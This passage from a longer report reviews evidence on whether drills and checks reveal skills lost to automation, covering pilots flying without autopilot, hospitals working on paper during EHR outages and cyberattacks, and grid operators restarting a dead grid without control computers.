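Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 flew to it without difficulty. After that, many lost track of the flight. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Four never set the final approach course printed on the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must climb away, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed all three phases without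 these errors. The pilots still knew how to work the radios, but they often failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the alerting system's warnings of instrument failures and introduced three faults. One made the pilot's altimeter lag, and another skewed the pilot's heading indicator, but the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators kept working. The third made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

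| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| False airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, which can happen if it flies too slowly. As a stall approaches, a device called a stick shaker rattles the control column. With false airspeed readings, 15 of the 16 pilots flew until the stick shaker went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added power. Nearly all the pilots diagnosed the fault, but many took dangerously long. Half solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the other half had between 4 and 13.

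Pilots who said they practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others with any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers think that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates may keep their skills, and that those whose minds wander may lose them. That would be encouraging, because following along requires no extra resources. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlations could equally mean that weaker pilots are more prone to mind-wandering.

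This withdrawal test shows that 16 very experienced pilots could mostly control the aircraft without automation but mostly could not navigate it without mistakes. It doesn't prove that automation eroded these skills, because it had no baseline from the same pilots years earlier and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Some of the faults may always have been hard to diagnose. On a real flight, the second pilot would speak up and catch some of the errors.

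### What a check of hand-flying misses

With the autopilot, flight director and flight management computer all off, 15 of the 16 pilots made at least one significant navigation error. An airline would miss this weakness if it switched off only the autopilot and flight director and had the same pilots fly a programmed approach. Most would pass, and the airline could report that its pilots can fly without automation, even though the check left out the skills that fade. The pilots' results fit Arthur and colleagues' finding that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones.

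Control of the aircraft is also much easier to examine. A simulator records speed and altitude continuously, so an examiner can see when the speed drifts by 10 knots. But a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position may fly steadily until the next turn, so to catch this an examiner has to ask where the aircraft is or set a task that depends on knowing.

In *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, Petitt (2018) suspects that pilots' lack of understanding matters more than the loss of "stick and rudder" skills, which experts have blamed for several crashes. If she is right, an airline that responds to such a crash with more hand-flying practice will be addressing the less important problem.

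### Recent practice and hand-flying

Even the good results for control skills are open to doubt, because Casner's pilots were volunteers, and pilots who are confident of their skills may be more likely to volunteer. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. A major European airline picked pilots at random and put the experiment on their work schedules, though volunteers replaced two captains who reported sick.

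The researchers chose two groups that differed as much as possible in how much practice they had: 27 long-haul captains on the Airbus A340 and 30 short-haul first officers on the smaller A320.

| Average | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 | 30 |
| Total flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |

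Each pilot flew a 45-minute arrival into Munich in the early hours. After a missed approach, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to fly the second approach and landing by hand. The researchers measured how far each pilot strayed from the radio beams that mark the ideal path to the runway. To meet the licensing standard, pilots must stay within one "dot" on the display, a stricter limit than the full-scale needle deflection that Casner and colleagues counted as an error.

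Nine of the 57 pilots broke the limit at least once. Seven were captains (26% of the captains) and two were first officers (7%). The captains' typical deviation was also more than twice as large as the first officers', both sideways and vertically. The captains did worse despite having more than four times the flying experience, presumably because a long-haul captain spends most of those hours monitoring the autopilot.

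The comparison is confounded, though, because the captains were 20 years older and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Their latest simulator sessions had also concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had been practicing manual flying. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that the licensing limits are the same for everyone and that the two cockpits are very similar, but their design cannot separate the effect of practice from that of age. An earlier study by Ebbatson, which they summarize, provides better evidence that recent practice matters. He found that airline pilots' hand-flying in the few weeks before the test predicted their performance better than hours accumulated over a career.

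Every pilot in the Munich experiment had four simulator sessions a year, but a quarter of the captains would have failed this approach if it had been an official check. They had presumably passed their official checks, since they were still flying for the airline. They may have done worse in the experiment because pilots brush up before a session they know about, or because a check rarely combines fatigue, a missed approach and the loss of two systems.

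Asking pilots about their skills would not have been a reliable check either. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Gillen in which pilots flew below the certification standard and overrated their own flying.

### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether a familiar exercise measures pilots' readiness for emergencies. They put 18 working 747 pilots, half of them captains, through a stall, an engine failure on takeoff, and wind shear, a sudden change in wind that is most dangerous near the ground. Each pilot faced each emergency both as airlines present it in training and in a form that training does not normally include.

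All 18 pilots gave the correct response every time when the emergencies followed the training script, according to a summary from the journal's publisher, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, adds that their responses then varied much more and that some never recognized what was happening. The pilots also responded more slowly, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*.

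An airline that ran only the scripted version would have recorded a perfect score. That score would have accurately measured the pilots' knowledge of the procedures, but they knew in advance which procedure they would need. Geven pointed out that recognizing an emergency in its many possible forms is a separate skill, which pilots have to learn and which predictable drills leave out.

Kinney criticizes the experiment on several grounds. The researchers told the pilots that the experiment did not assess their personal skills, so some may not have tried as hard as they would in a real emergency. The second pilot again helped only when asked, although airlines train crews to solve problems together. Both conditions could have lowered scores in general, but they don't explain why the same pilots did so much better with the familiar versions.

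Later experiments measured the effect using stalls. For *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* (2014), Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues taught pilots in a Boeing 737-800 simulator to recover from stalls at high and low altitude. Kinney reports that 73% applied the correct procedure on the first attempt and that instructors trained the rest until they could do it. The pilots then flew an approach, having been told they would take over by hand at 480 feet. At 2,100 feet, a strong tailwind abruptly stalled the aircraft. Only 22% applied the correct procedure, although all of them had demonstrated it shortly before.

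That experiment had no comparable stall that the pilots expected, so the difference might partly reflect a harder stall. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, addressed this by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once as a surprise. To set up the surprise, they told the pilot that the stall exercises were over and that the next part of the session concerned illusions of motion. They then asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale displayed low down beside the throttles, and stalled the aircraft while he was looking at it. Half of the pilots got the surprise stall first.

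Landman and colleagues scored four steps of the recovery procedure that the FAA recommends:

| Step | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower it enough, and for long enough, to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
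| Use the trim control to help keep it down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot completed more steps when surprised, and five completed three fewer. The average time before the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and had to switch.

Still, every pilot recovered, and surprise increased the average altitude loss only from 1,508 to 1,693 feet. After a short briefing and a practice session, many also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that thoroughly trained pilots might withstand surprise better.

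Kinney objects that the pilots were looking away from their instruments, so distraction may have caused the errors. This matters less to an airline than to a psychologist who wants to isolate the effect of surprise, because real emergencies also begin while the pilot is attending to something else, and the pilots found the distraction realistic.

Long experience does not seem to protect pilots from the effect. Kinney describes McKinney and Davis's study of US Air Force accident reports, which found that pilots with more flight hours were better at handling a malfunction that happened exactly as they had practiced it. Flight hours made no such difference when the malfunction was part of a wider emergency that the pilots had never practiced. Airlines therefore cannot assume that veteran pilots will manage emergencies that drills leave out.

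### Recurrent checks and the rules on manual flying

US rules require an airline captain to pass a proficiency check every year and, about halfway between checks, to pass another one or complete simulator training. European airlines have traditionally checked their pilots every six months. In a typical check, an examiner watches the pilots fly a simulator through maneuvers and failures. The FAA publishes its list of maneuvers, which includes an engine failure on takeoff, an approach to a stall and a missed approach. Pilots therefore know the date and much of the content in advance, though they may not know when each event will occur.

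The check uses a standard list to treat all pilots alike, which matters because a pilot who fails can lose the right to fly. But the list encourages airlines to train for those items in the form the check uses. In a study it commissioned on startle and surprise, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes emergencies as a permanent part of airline training and unexpected events as something that programs may include to some extent.

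Other rules require recent experience. Casner and colleagues trace them to a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their control skills held up, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognize abnormal situations got much worse. US rules therefore let pilots without passengers go almost two years without flying and still take off in good weather, but only six months before they lose the right to fly on instruments alone. These rules were meant for pilots who had stopped flying, so an airline pilot who crosses the Pacific every week easily satisfies them even though the autopilot does nearly all the flying.

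Regulators have responded to the accidents and experiments mainly through training. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots to recover from full stalls, to fly arrivals and departures by hand, and to fly by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable. Unreliable airspeed is the fault that brought 15 of Casner's 16 pilots close to a stall. In 2022 the FAA published *Flightpath Management*, an advisory circular that encourages airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand. The circular is not binding, and Petitt notes that pilots had few chances to follow earlier encouragement. Company policy can also discourage hand-flying. Kathy Abbott, an FAA specialist in how pilots use automation, told a meeting covered by the Flight Safety Foundation that pilots sometimes gave up too much responsibility to automated systems, partly because policies favoring automation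 gave the impression that their airlines did not trust them to fly.

Regulators have also begun to make training less predictable. Landman and colleagues cite 2015 recommendations from the FAA and EASA to include surprise in training for stalls and other upsets. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, advises airlines to vary the type and timing of training events. In 2012 it approved provisions for evidence-based training, AeroSafety World (2012) reported. Under this approach, airlines choose exercises using data on what goes wrong in actual operations, and assess general abilities such as decision-making as well as set maneuvers.

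An airline can vary the content of a check without hiding its date, as navies sometimes do. But genuine surprise is hard to arrange in a simulator, because pilots go there expecting something to break. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) included extra scenarios meant to surprise, because of doubts that enough pilots would be surprised. Landman's team needed an elaborate false story, which would work only once. If an airline used the same story every year, its pilots would soon warn one another. Even a varied check therefore probably overstates how well pilots would handle a surprise on an ordinary flight.

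### How much the safety record proves

Airlines can reply that scheduled checks are also training, and that flying has become very safe under this system. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025) reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 per million in a recent five-year period, and credits pilot training with a significant part in the improvement.

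The first half of this reply is convincing. Casner's 18 pilots handled the scripted emergencies without a mistake, almost certainly because airlines had drilled them in those emergencies for years. Airlines also had good reason to choose those emergencies, because an engine failure on takeoff leaves no time to look anything up. Regular practice keeps pilots ready to respond, and an airline that dropped the familiar drills to make room for surprises could become less safe.

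The accident rate is much weaker evidence that pilots could cope without automation. Engines, weather radar, collision warnings and the automation itself all improved over the same decades, so the overall rate doesn't show how much training contributed. It also counts all flights, and on nearly all of them pilots don't have to take over from failing automation. Suppose that an unexpected stall happened once in 20 million flights (an invented figure), that crews mishandled 78% of these stalls, as in Schroeder's experiment, and that every mishandled stall was fatal, which is far too pessimistic. The stalls would still cause only about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, well within the present rate of 0.14. Pilots could therefore have a serious weakness in manual skill even with an excellent safety record.

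Accident investigations give more direct evidence, though only about a few crews. In 2009 Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because of ice crystals, and the autopilot disconnected. The readings were wrong only temporarily, but the crew could not make sense of the situation, according to the New Zealand CAA's *Startle!* (2017). Also in 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled the nose up, although pilots routinely practice lowering it. The captain had more than 3,000 flight hours, according to Kinney. A standard check would probably have shown that he knew the procedure.

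Some evidence also favors the pilots. Kinney describes a review by Rivera and colleagues of voluntary safety reports from 1994 to 2013, which found 902 incidents where something surprised the crew. Landman and colleagues say that automation surprises pilots quite often, mostly without consequences. So pilots often handle the unexpected successfully, and the staged stalls may be among the more difficult surprises.

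In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) predict that unexpected events will become rarer and more peculiar as automation improves. They argue that airlines cannot keep writing a procedure for each one, because advanced aircraft can get into too many different states. If they are right, a test based on a list of known failures would cover a shrinking share of the situations in which pilots have to take over, even if every pilot kept passing it.

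## Hospitals: drills for working on paper, and what real outages showed

Many nurses and doctors started work after their hospitals had given up paper charts, so when the computers fail they have to use a method they never learned. Airline pilots, by contrast, all learn to fly by hand, even if some later get out of practice. During an outage, a hospital can cancel planned operations and send ambulances elsewhere, but the patients it has already admitted still need their medication on time.

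### What a hospital loses, and what staff do instead

Doctors use the electronic health record to prescribe drugs and order tests. Laboratories send results back through it, and nurses use it to see which medicines are due. Unlike paper forms, it also has safety checks for high-risk drugs such as insulin and warfarin. Hospitals call any period without the record "downtime". Some downtime is planned, for upgrades, and the rest comes from power cuts, faulty equipment and cyberattacks.

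Cyberattacks tend to cause the worst outages, because a hospital under attack may have to shut everything off. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries. In various attacks, staff lost phones, pagers, digital X-rays, anesthetic machines and fetal monitors as well as patient records.

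*What Goes Up, Must Come Down* (Lyon, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the downtime procedure of a Sydney health district with four hospitals and 14,000 staff. Once executives declare downtime, everyone must log out, even if the electronic record still seems to work. Clerks look up arriving patients in an offline index and give anyone they cannot find a temporary number. Each clinical area has a backup computer, called a downtime viewer, which holds the past seven days of data on current patients. Staff print medication lists from it. To change a dose, a doctor marks the old order as stopped on the printout and writes a new one on a paper chart.

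Staff also note every admission, transfer, birth, death and change of treatment on a tracking form, because someone will have to enter these into the electronic record later. When the record is working again, doctors and pharmacists work in pairs to copy the medication changes into it. A pair needs two to three hours for an area that uses many drugs, such as a cardiology ward. The ward stays on paper until they finish, because a nurse who relied on a half-updated record could give the same dose twice.

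*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the laboratory's own procedure at a US hospital. Samples arrive under special downtime numbers. The analyzers still run, but technicians copy out the orders and results by hand. They read through all the printed results for any that need immediate action, report those directly to the physician, and fax or carry the rest.

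### Skills that staff never had

By 2015, 96% of US hospitals had electronic records, up from 72% in 2011. A nurse who qualified in 2015 may now have worked for eleven years without using paper records.

Nurses told Larsen et al. that they had no formal training for downtime and relied on senior colleagues who had worked before electronic health records. Those colleagues then had to help younger staff while looking after their own patients. In 1983, Bainbridge saw the same dependence on experienced workers in automated plants, and hospitals will also lose such workers as they retire.

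Younger staff also can't draw on earlier practice, which makes relearning a skill faster than learning it for the first time, so a hospital can't count on them to pick up paper charting quickly during an outage. A test for declining performance, like the colonoscopy study of experienced endoscopists discussed later, would miss this gap.

Recent experience of working on paper may help hospitals during an outage. In February 2024 a ransomware attack, in which criminals scramble files and demand payment to restore them, spread through software used across Romania. The authorities told more than 100 hospitals to disconnect from the internet. *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper* (Tidy, 2026) reports that some doctors said the return to older methods was easier because Romania had gone digital fairly recently. Nobody measured this effect, but if the doctors are right, a hospital's ability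 to work on paper shrinks every year, even if its written procedure stays the same.

### Incident reports and laboratory delays

Lyon and colleagues cite an analysis of US patient safety reports in which nearly half of the downtime incidents involved a missing procedure or one that staff did not follow. The analysis covered 80,381 reports, of which 76 explicitly described a safety problem during downtime. Of these 76, 37 concerned laboratory orders and results, and 11 concerned medication.

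In 35 of the 76 incidents (46%), the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff did not follow it. In another 21 (28%), staff carried out the procedure successfully but a safety problem still occurred, which suggests that a hospital needs more than a good procedure and staff who follow it. These figures can't be used to estimate how often downtime procedures fail, because an outage that staff handle well produces no incident report.

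Larsen and colleagues came closer to measuring performance. They studied two mid-Atlantic hospitals in the same network after a ransomware attack in 2016. All systems were down for about 48 hours, and staff restored them one at a time over the next 48. The researchers compared the laboratory's paper records for 15 common emergency department tests at one of the hospitals, which had 300 beds, with electronic data from the same period a year earlier.

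Eleven of the 15 tests took longer during the outage. On average, the time from a sample's arrival to a completed test rose by 20 minutes, or 62%. A complete blood count took 8 minutes longer and a magnesium test 36 minutes longer. The other four tests appeared faster, but Larsen and colleagues had too little downtime data on them to draw a conclusion.

The true delays were probably much longer. Technicians were supposed to write down when they reported each result, but they rarely did, so the 20 minutes don't include the slow steps of checking printouts and getting them to a doctor. People who had worked through the outage described delays of several hours. At the second hospital, none of the paper records were complete enough to analyze.

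Some of the delay came from poor execution. Interviewees said that some colleagues knew only half of a procedure and made up something "close enough" for the rest, which caused more trouble when the next shift took over. Out-of-date copies of the procedures were also mixed in with the current ones.

But better training could not have solved the laboratory's main problem. The laboratory can process about 6,000 tests an hour, and only 15% of them normally need a person. If every test needed a person, the staff would have nearly seven times as many to handle, and Larsen and colleagues judged it physically impossible to provide enough staff for that. The only workable fallback was to do fewer tests. Doctors and nurses in other departments did not know this and kept ordering the full range, so the laboratory was soon overloaded. A drill inside the laboratory could not have revealed this problem,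 because it came from other departments' orders.

Other studies have found delays elsewhere in the hospital. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) examines a breakdown that lasted several days in a Swedish county of 457,000 people. According to Lyon and colleagues, it found a median increase of 76 minutes in the length of an emergency visit. The effect seems to be smaller in the operating room. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* reports a comparison in which patients exposed to downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in the hospital afterward.

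### Six days on paper in Australia

In May 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack disrupted hospitals in the United Kingdom. A 700-bed teaching hospital in Australia installed hundreds of security patches to protect itself, and one of them treated the hospital's own staff logins as a threat. *Management of a critical downtime event involving integrated electronic health record* (Dave, Boorman and Walker, 2020) describes the incident, drawing on interviews with nine people who took part.

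The failure was partial at first, which made it harder to manage. Staff who were already logged in could keep working, but those starting a shift could not log in. The system seemed to recover, staff began copying their notes back into it, and then it failed again. For a time some patients had both paper and electronic records, which several interviewees called a "dangerous zone". Executives finally put all inpatient wards on paper and kept the electronic record for the emergency department and outpatient clinics.

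Telling more than 5,500 staff about this was difficult. Nurses who were busy with patients did not read e-mails. The hospital hesitated to use its loudspeakers for fear of alarming patients, but they worked well when it used them. Wards ran short of paper forms. The downtime viewer was meant for shorter outages, so its medication data nearly expired.

The hospital had finished introducing its electronic system only two months before the outage, but some staff had never worked with anything else. One interviewee recalled colleagues looking at a paper record and asking what it meant.

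Teams of nurses, doctors and pharmacists moved the medication records back in two days of intensive work, using a checklist written for the purpose. Dave and colleagues contrast this with a US hospital that needed more than a week after a 33-hour outage. Re-entry time evidently depends on much more than the length of the outage.

The interviewees were proud of how they had coped, and several said that no patient came to harm. That may be true, but Dave and colleagues did not examine clinical data or interview patients. Four of the nine interviewees were executives, some of whom had run the response. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) did check patient records after an unplanned outage in a London intensive care unit. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* compared the paper drug charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing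 allergy, although pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts at the time.

The Australian hospital's policy called for four planned downtimes a year, all at night to avoid disturbing patient care. Most of the staff who would have to write on paper during a daytime outage were not at work then. Interviewees wanted practice during business hours, and Dave and colleagues agreed that the night-time practice may not have prepared staff adequately.

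### A drill program in Sydney

The Sydney district runs drills at each of its hospitals at least every six months. Health informatics staff, who support the electronic record, pick at least three clinical areas and staff within them at random. The chosen staff must find the box of paper forms and the downtime viewer, log in, look up a patient's medications, print the medication record, and go through the steps for returning to the electronic system. The informatics staff then report each hospital's results.

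These drills sensibly select nurses at random, so a manager can't put forward the most capable one. But the tasks mostly involve finding and operating the backup. A nurse could pass without giving a drug from a handwritten chart, and nobody tests whether a doctor can write a safe prescription on one. Lyon and colleagues don't say how long a drill lasts, though the tasks look as if they would take only minutes.

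The district also has staff check the viewers every day, which tests the backup and keeps people familiar with logging in. The checks showed that about once a week, a viewer somewhere in the district fails to update. Without them, nobody would notice the fault, and a ward could start an outage with an old medication list.

In May 2022 the district needed to take the record down for about eight hours for an upgrade, and it used the downtime to test its revised procedure with real patients. A committee had met weekly since March to prepare. Most staff had 30-minute training sessions, and pharmacists, doctors and emergency department staff had longer ones. The district also paid for extra staff. It scheduled the start for 10 p.m. on a Friday because it expected to have fewer patients and give less medication than usual.

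During the eight hours, 86 people came to the emergency departments, the hospitals admitted 30 patients, and staff gave roughly 2,700 doses of medication. The district finished returning to the electronic record within six hours. It recorded no major incidents.

Afterward, 83 staff answered a survey. More than 95% had known about the downtime in advance, and 87% said they were at least partly aware of their own role. But 51% did not know about the online downtime resources, and 27% had not felt supported. The 83 were volunteers from a workforce of 14,000, so the figures for all staff could be quite different.

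Informatics staff reported that people on some wards did not know how to use the tracking form. Others used some paper forms poorly, including the national medication chart, because they lacked training. The informatics staff also reported that information went missing at night handovers in the larger hospitals, which had no one assigned to help with the procedure. Some people went back to the electronic record before the official announcement and then had to enter their information again.

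Lyon and colleagues identified 24 areas for improvement. The district shortened its announcements, added text messages and a communications checklist, put more support staff on night shifts at the larger hospitals, and gave more training on paper forms and on re-entering medications. It also planned to bring the drills together on one statewide platform.

Lyon and colleagues call the event a success with "staff well prepared". That seems generous, because the paper medication charts caused trouble even with two months' notice, extra staff and a quiet night. An unplanned outage on a Monday morning would presumably go worse. Still, the district learned far more from this one night than it could have from its six-monthly drills, because staff had to treat patients using the forms, whereas the drills only required them to find the forms.

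### Hours of practice, weeks of outage

On February 19, 2026, ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center, which shut down its entire network to contain the damage. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the attack affected phones as well as the electronic record and that the center closed all its clinics in the state. Its hospitals and emergency departments stayed open on downtime procedures. *#UMMCStrong, Always* (University of Mississippi Medical Center, 2026), written by the head of the center eight days after the attack, describes staff pushing the computers on wheels aside and replacing them with binders and "reams of paper". The center announced the same day that it could read its patient records again. The clinics reopened on March 2, with extended hours to work through the canceled appointments, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

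In October 2026 an attack on New Mexico's UNM Health System forced the state's only top-level trauma center to send ambulances elsewhere, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026). The most recent case, which is still going on, began when Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire detected network trouble on the afternoon of November 8, 2026. The hospital had its phones back by November 16 but remained on downtime procedures, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital restores phone network; other systems stay down*. It expected to fix the outage by November 30 but missed that date. On December 2 it had restored only "several internal programs" and could not say when the rest would return, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*. The hospital calls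 it a "cyber incident" and has not described it further.

| Event | Length | Effect on services |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney district, planned, May 2022 | 8 hours | No significant effect reported |
| US hospital network, 2016 | 2 days with nothing, then 2 days of gradual return | Tests delayed, by hours according to staff |
| Australian teaching hospital, 2017 | 6 days | Services continued, according to staff |
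| University of Mississippi Medical Center, 2026 | About 8 days without records | All clinics closed until March 2 |
| Monadnock Community Hospital, 2026 | 24 days by December 2, and continuing | Some elective surgery and outpatient appointments canceled |

By December 2, Monadnock's outage had lasted 72 times as long as Sydney's planned downtime. Some of the problems in a long outage hardly exist in a short one. An eight-hour downtime can fall within a single night shift, but over three weeks every employee has to work on paper and hand over to colleagues who are doing the same. A viewer with seven days of data, even if it survives the attack, becomes useless in the second week. Larsen and colleagues note that hospitals' plans often leave out a total shutdown because planners assume that at least a read-only copy of the records will survive. Sydney's procedure has a similar gap. Its backup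 for X-rays and scans is a web page on the hospital network, and Lyon and colleagues say that the district has no ready alternative if the network goes down.

Fatigue also builds up, as Australian staff found within six days. Paper accumulates too, and someone eventually has to enter all of it into the record or file it with the record. Hospitals in long outages cut back their services, which makes the work manageable but harms patients, for example by postponing operations, and ward drills can't measure that harm.

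Staff who are new to paper are likely to make the most mistakes in the first hours, which even a short drill covers. Eight hours at full daytime load would therefore be a fairly severe test of skill. But it would be a poor test of whether the hospital could keep going for three weeks, which depends more on staffing, supplies and decisions about what to cancel.

Simulations reduce the load even further. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes training at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea, which typically has 3,500 outpatient visits a day. Staff took seven simulated patients through a complete outpatient visit, from registration to payment. The scenario assumed that the network would stay up, so staff could prescribe through an emergency program that runs on the hospital's messaging system. They were practicing with a substitute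 system as much as working by hand. This is sensible preparation for a failed software update, but less so for an outage like the one in Mississippi, where the network was off.

### What hospitals have to exercise

A federal emergency preparedness rule, as revised in 2019, requires US hospitals that treat Medicare patients to hold two exercises a year. One must be operational, with the wider community if possible, and the other can be a tabletop exercise. A hospital that activates its emergency plan in a real disaster may skip its next operational exercise. Accreditors whose approval counts for Medicare must apply standards at least as strict.

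The rule sets no minimum length. Hospitals also choose the scenarios based on their own risk assessments, so a hospital that practices for floods and bus crashes can comply without anyone using paper charts.

The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, deals more directly with computers and requires a plan for operating in an emergency. But as the rule stood at the start of 2025, periodic testing of that plan was "addressable", meaning a hospital could do something else if it documented why testing was not reasonable. The rule set no length for the tests either. Larsen and colleagues concluded in 2019 that US rules require hospitals to have a downtime plan but don't explain how to build one or check that it works.

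More specific guidance is voluntary. The federal government's SAFER guides, on the safe use of electronic records, recommend regular downtime drills. From 2024, Medicare required hospitals to attest that they assess themselves against the guides every year, but not that they follow them. AMC PSO, a patient safety group linked to Harvard's hospitals, invited hospitals to "accept, modify, or reject" the recommendations in its *EHR Downtime* (2017). Sydney's six-monthly drills are the district's own policy.

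The hospitals in Larsen's study complied with the applicable regulations before, during and after the ransomware attack. Their laboratory had taken part in some drills without computers, but the emergency department had still not held a comprehensive downtime drill when the researchers arrived after the attack.

### Thin evidence that drills help

None of these studies compares how hospitals with and without drills coped in a real outage. Some staff at the Australian hospital credited their downtime plans with keeping the response calm. In *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, a study of another major breakdown, staff in areas with clear guidance thought there was little risk to safety. Both findings are staff impressions. Well-run wards probably also have better guidance and hold more drills, so even a measured difference would be hard to attribute to the guidance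 or drills themselves.

People who have been through outages still tend to recommend practice. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* calls for hospitals to take services down deliberately to test their backups, much as Google and Netflix do. *When all computers shut down*, an account of a cyberattack on a general hospital, recommends simulated attacks and training in manual documentation. I think they are right, because people generally do unfamiliar tasks badly, but their advice is based on experience, not on measurements of whether practice helps.

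Better evidence is hard to get because an outage takes down the computers that normally record when a test came back or a nurse gave a drug. Straw and colleagues point out that an attack can also disable the software that staff use to report incidents. They found 316 distinct kinds or instances of harm, 132 in published studies and 184 in Reddit posts, but could not combine the results into an overall estimate.

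Before a planned downtime, a hospital can arrange to record data that would be lost in a real outage. It could have someone in the laboratory note when each result reaches a doctor, and have pharmacists compare every paper drug chart with the electronic orders, as Mehta and colleagues did in London. Repeating this at each planned downtime would show whether staff were making fewer errors. Lyon and colleagues published the number of births and deaths during Sydney's eight hours on paper, but no count of medication errors.

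## Power grids: rehearsing restoration without the control computers

The Sydney hospitals learned most from the night they took their records down on purpose, but nobody would let a power company black out a region to practice restarting it. Power companies test some parts of a restart separately and rehearse the whole on simulators. They learn how everything works together only in a real blackout. Large blackouts are so rare that an operator can work an entire career without restoring a dead grid.

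### How operators restart a dead grid

Most large power plants cannot start while the grid is dead, because their pumps, fans and controls normally draw power from it. A restart without outside power, called a black start, depends on the few plants that can start alone. These are typically hydroelectric stations, which need little power to open their gates, and gas turbines with their own diesel generators.

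The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC (2017), describes how US grid companies go about it in *Planning Restoration Absent SCADA or EMS*. The main steps are:

1. Operators in the control room find out what still works. They agree on a strategy with the reliability coordinator, who oversees the grid across a wide area, and call the black-start plants.
2. Staff at each black-start plant bring a generator up to speed, but connect it to nothing until the operators tell them to.
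3. The operators energize a "cranking path", a planned route of lines and substations that carries power to a larger plant so that it can start too.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks, giving the generators time to adjust to each one.
5. Each restored area runs as a separate "island". When the voltages of two islands rise and fall in step, staff close the switch between them, and they continue until the grid is whole.

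The fourth step is delicate because generation has to match consumption at every moment. If operators connect too many customers at once, the generators slow down, protective equipment may disconnect them, and the island goes dark again. Customers also draw more power than they did before the blackout, because refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all start together. During Portugal's restart in 2025, operators began with blocks of about 5 megawatts, then moved to 10 and 30, according to INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, but some of the islands still collapsed.

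### What operators lose with the computers

Operators normally do much of this work from their desks. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system brings them readings from the substations and lets them open and close the breakers there, which are heavy switches that connect or disconnect lines and equipment. An energy management system (EMS) uses the readings to estimate the condition of the whole network and calculate what would happen if a line or plant failed.

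Without these systems, control room operators cannot see voltages, tell which breakers are closed, or switch anything remotely. The screens may stay on but receive no data if the fault is in the communication lines to the substations. The breakers still work, however, and someone at the substation can operate them. Manual restoration therefore needs people at the substations, people in the control room who can keep track of the network on paper, and a way for the two groups to talk.

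### Eight organizations explain their plans

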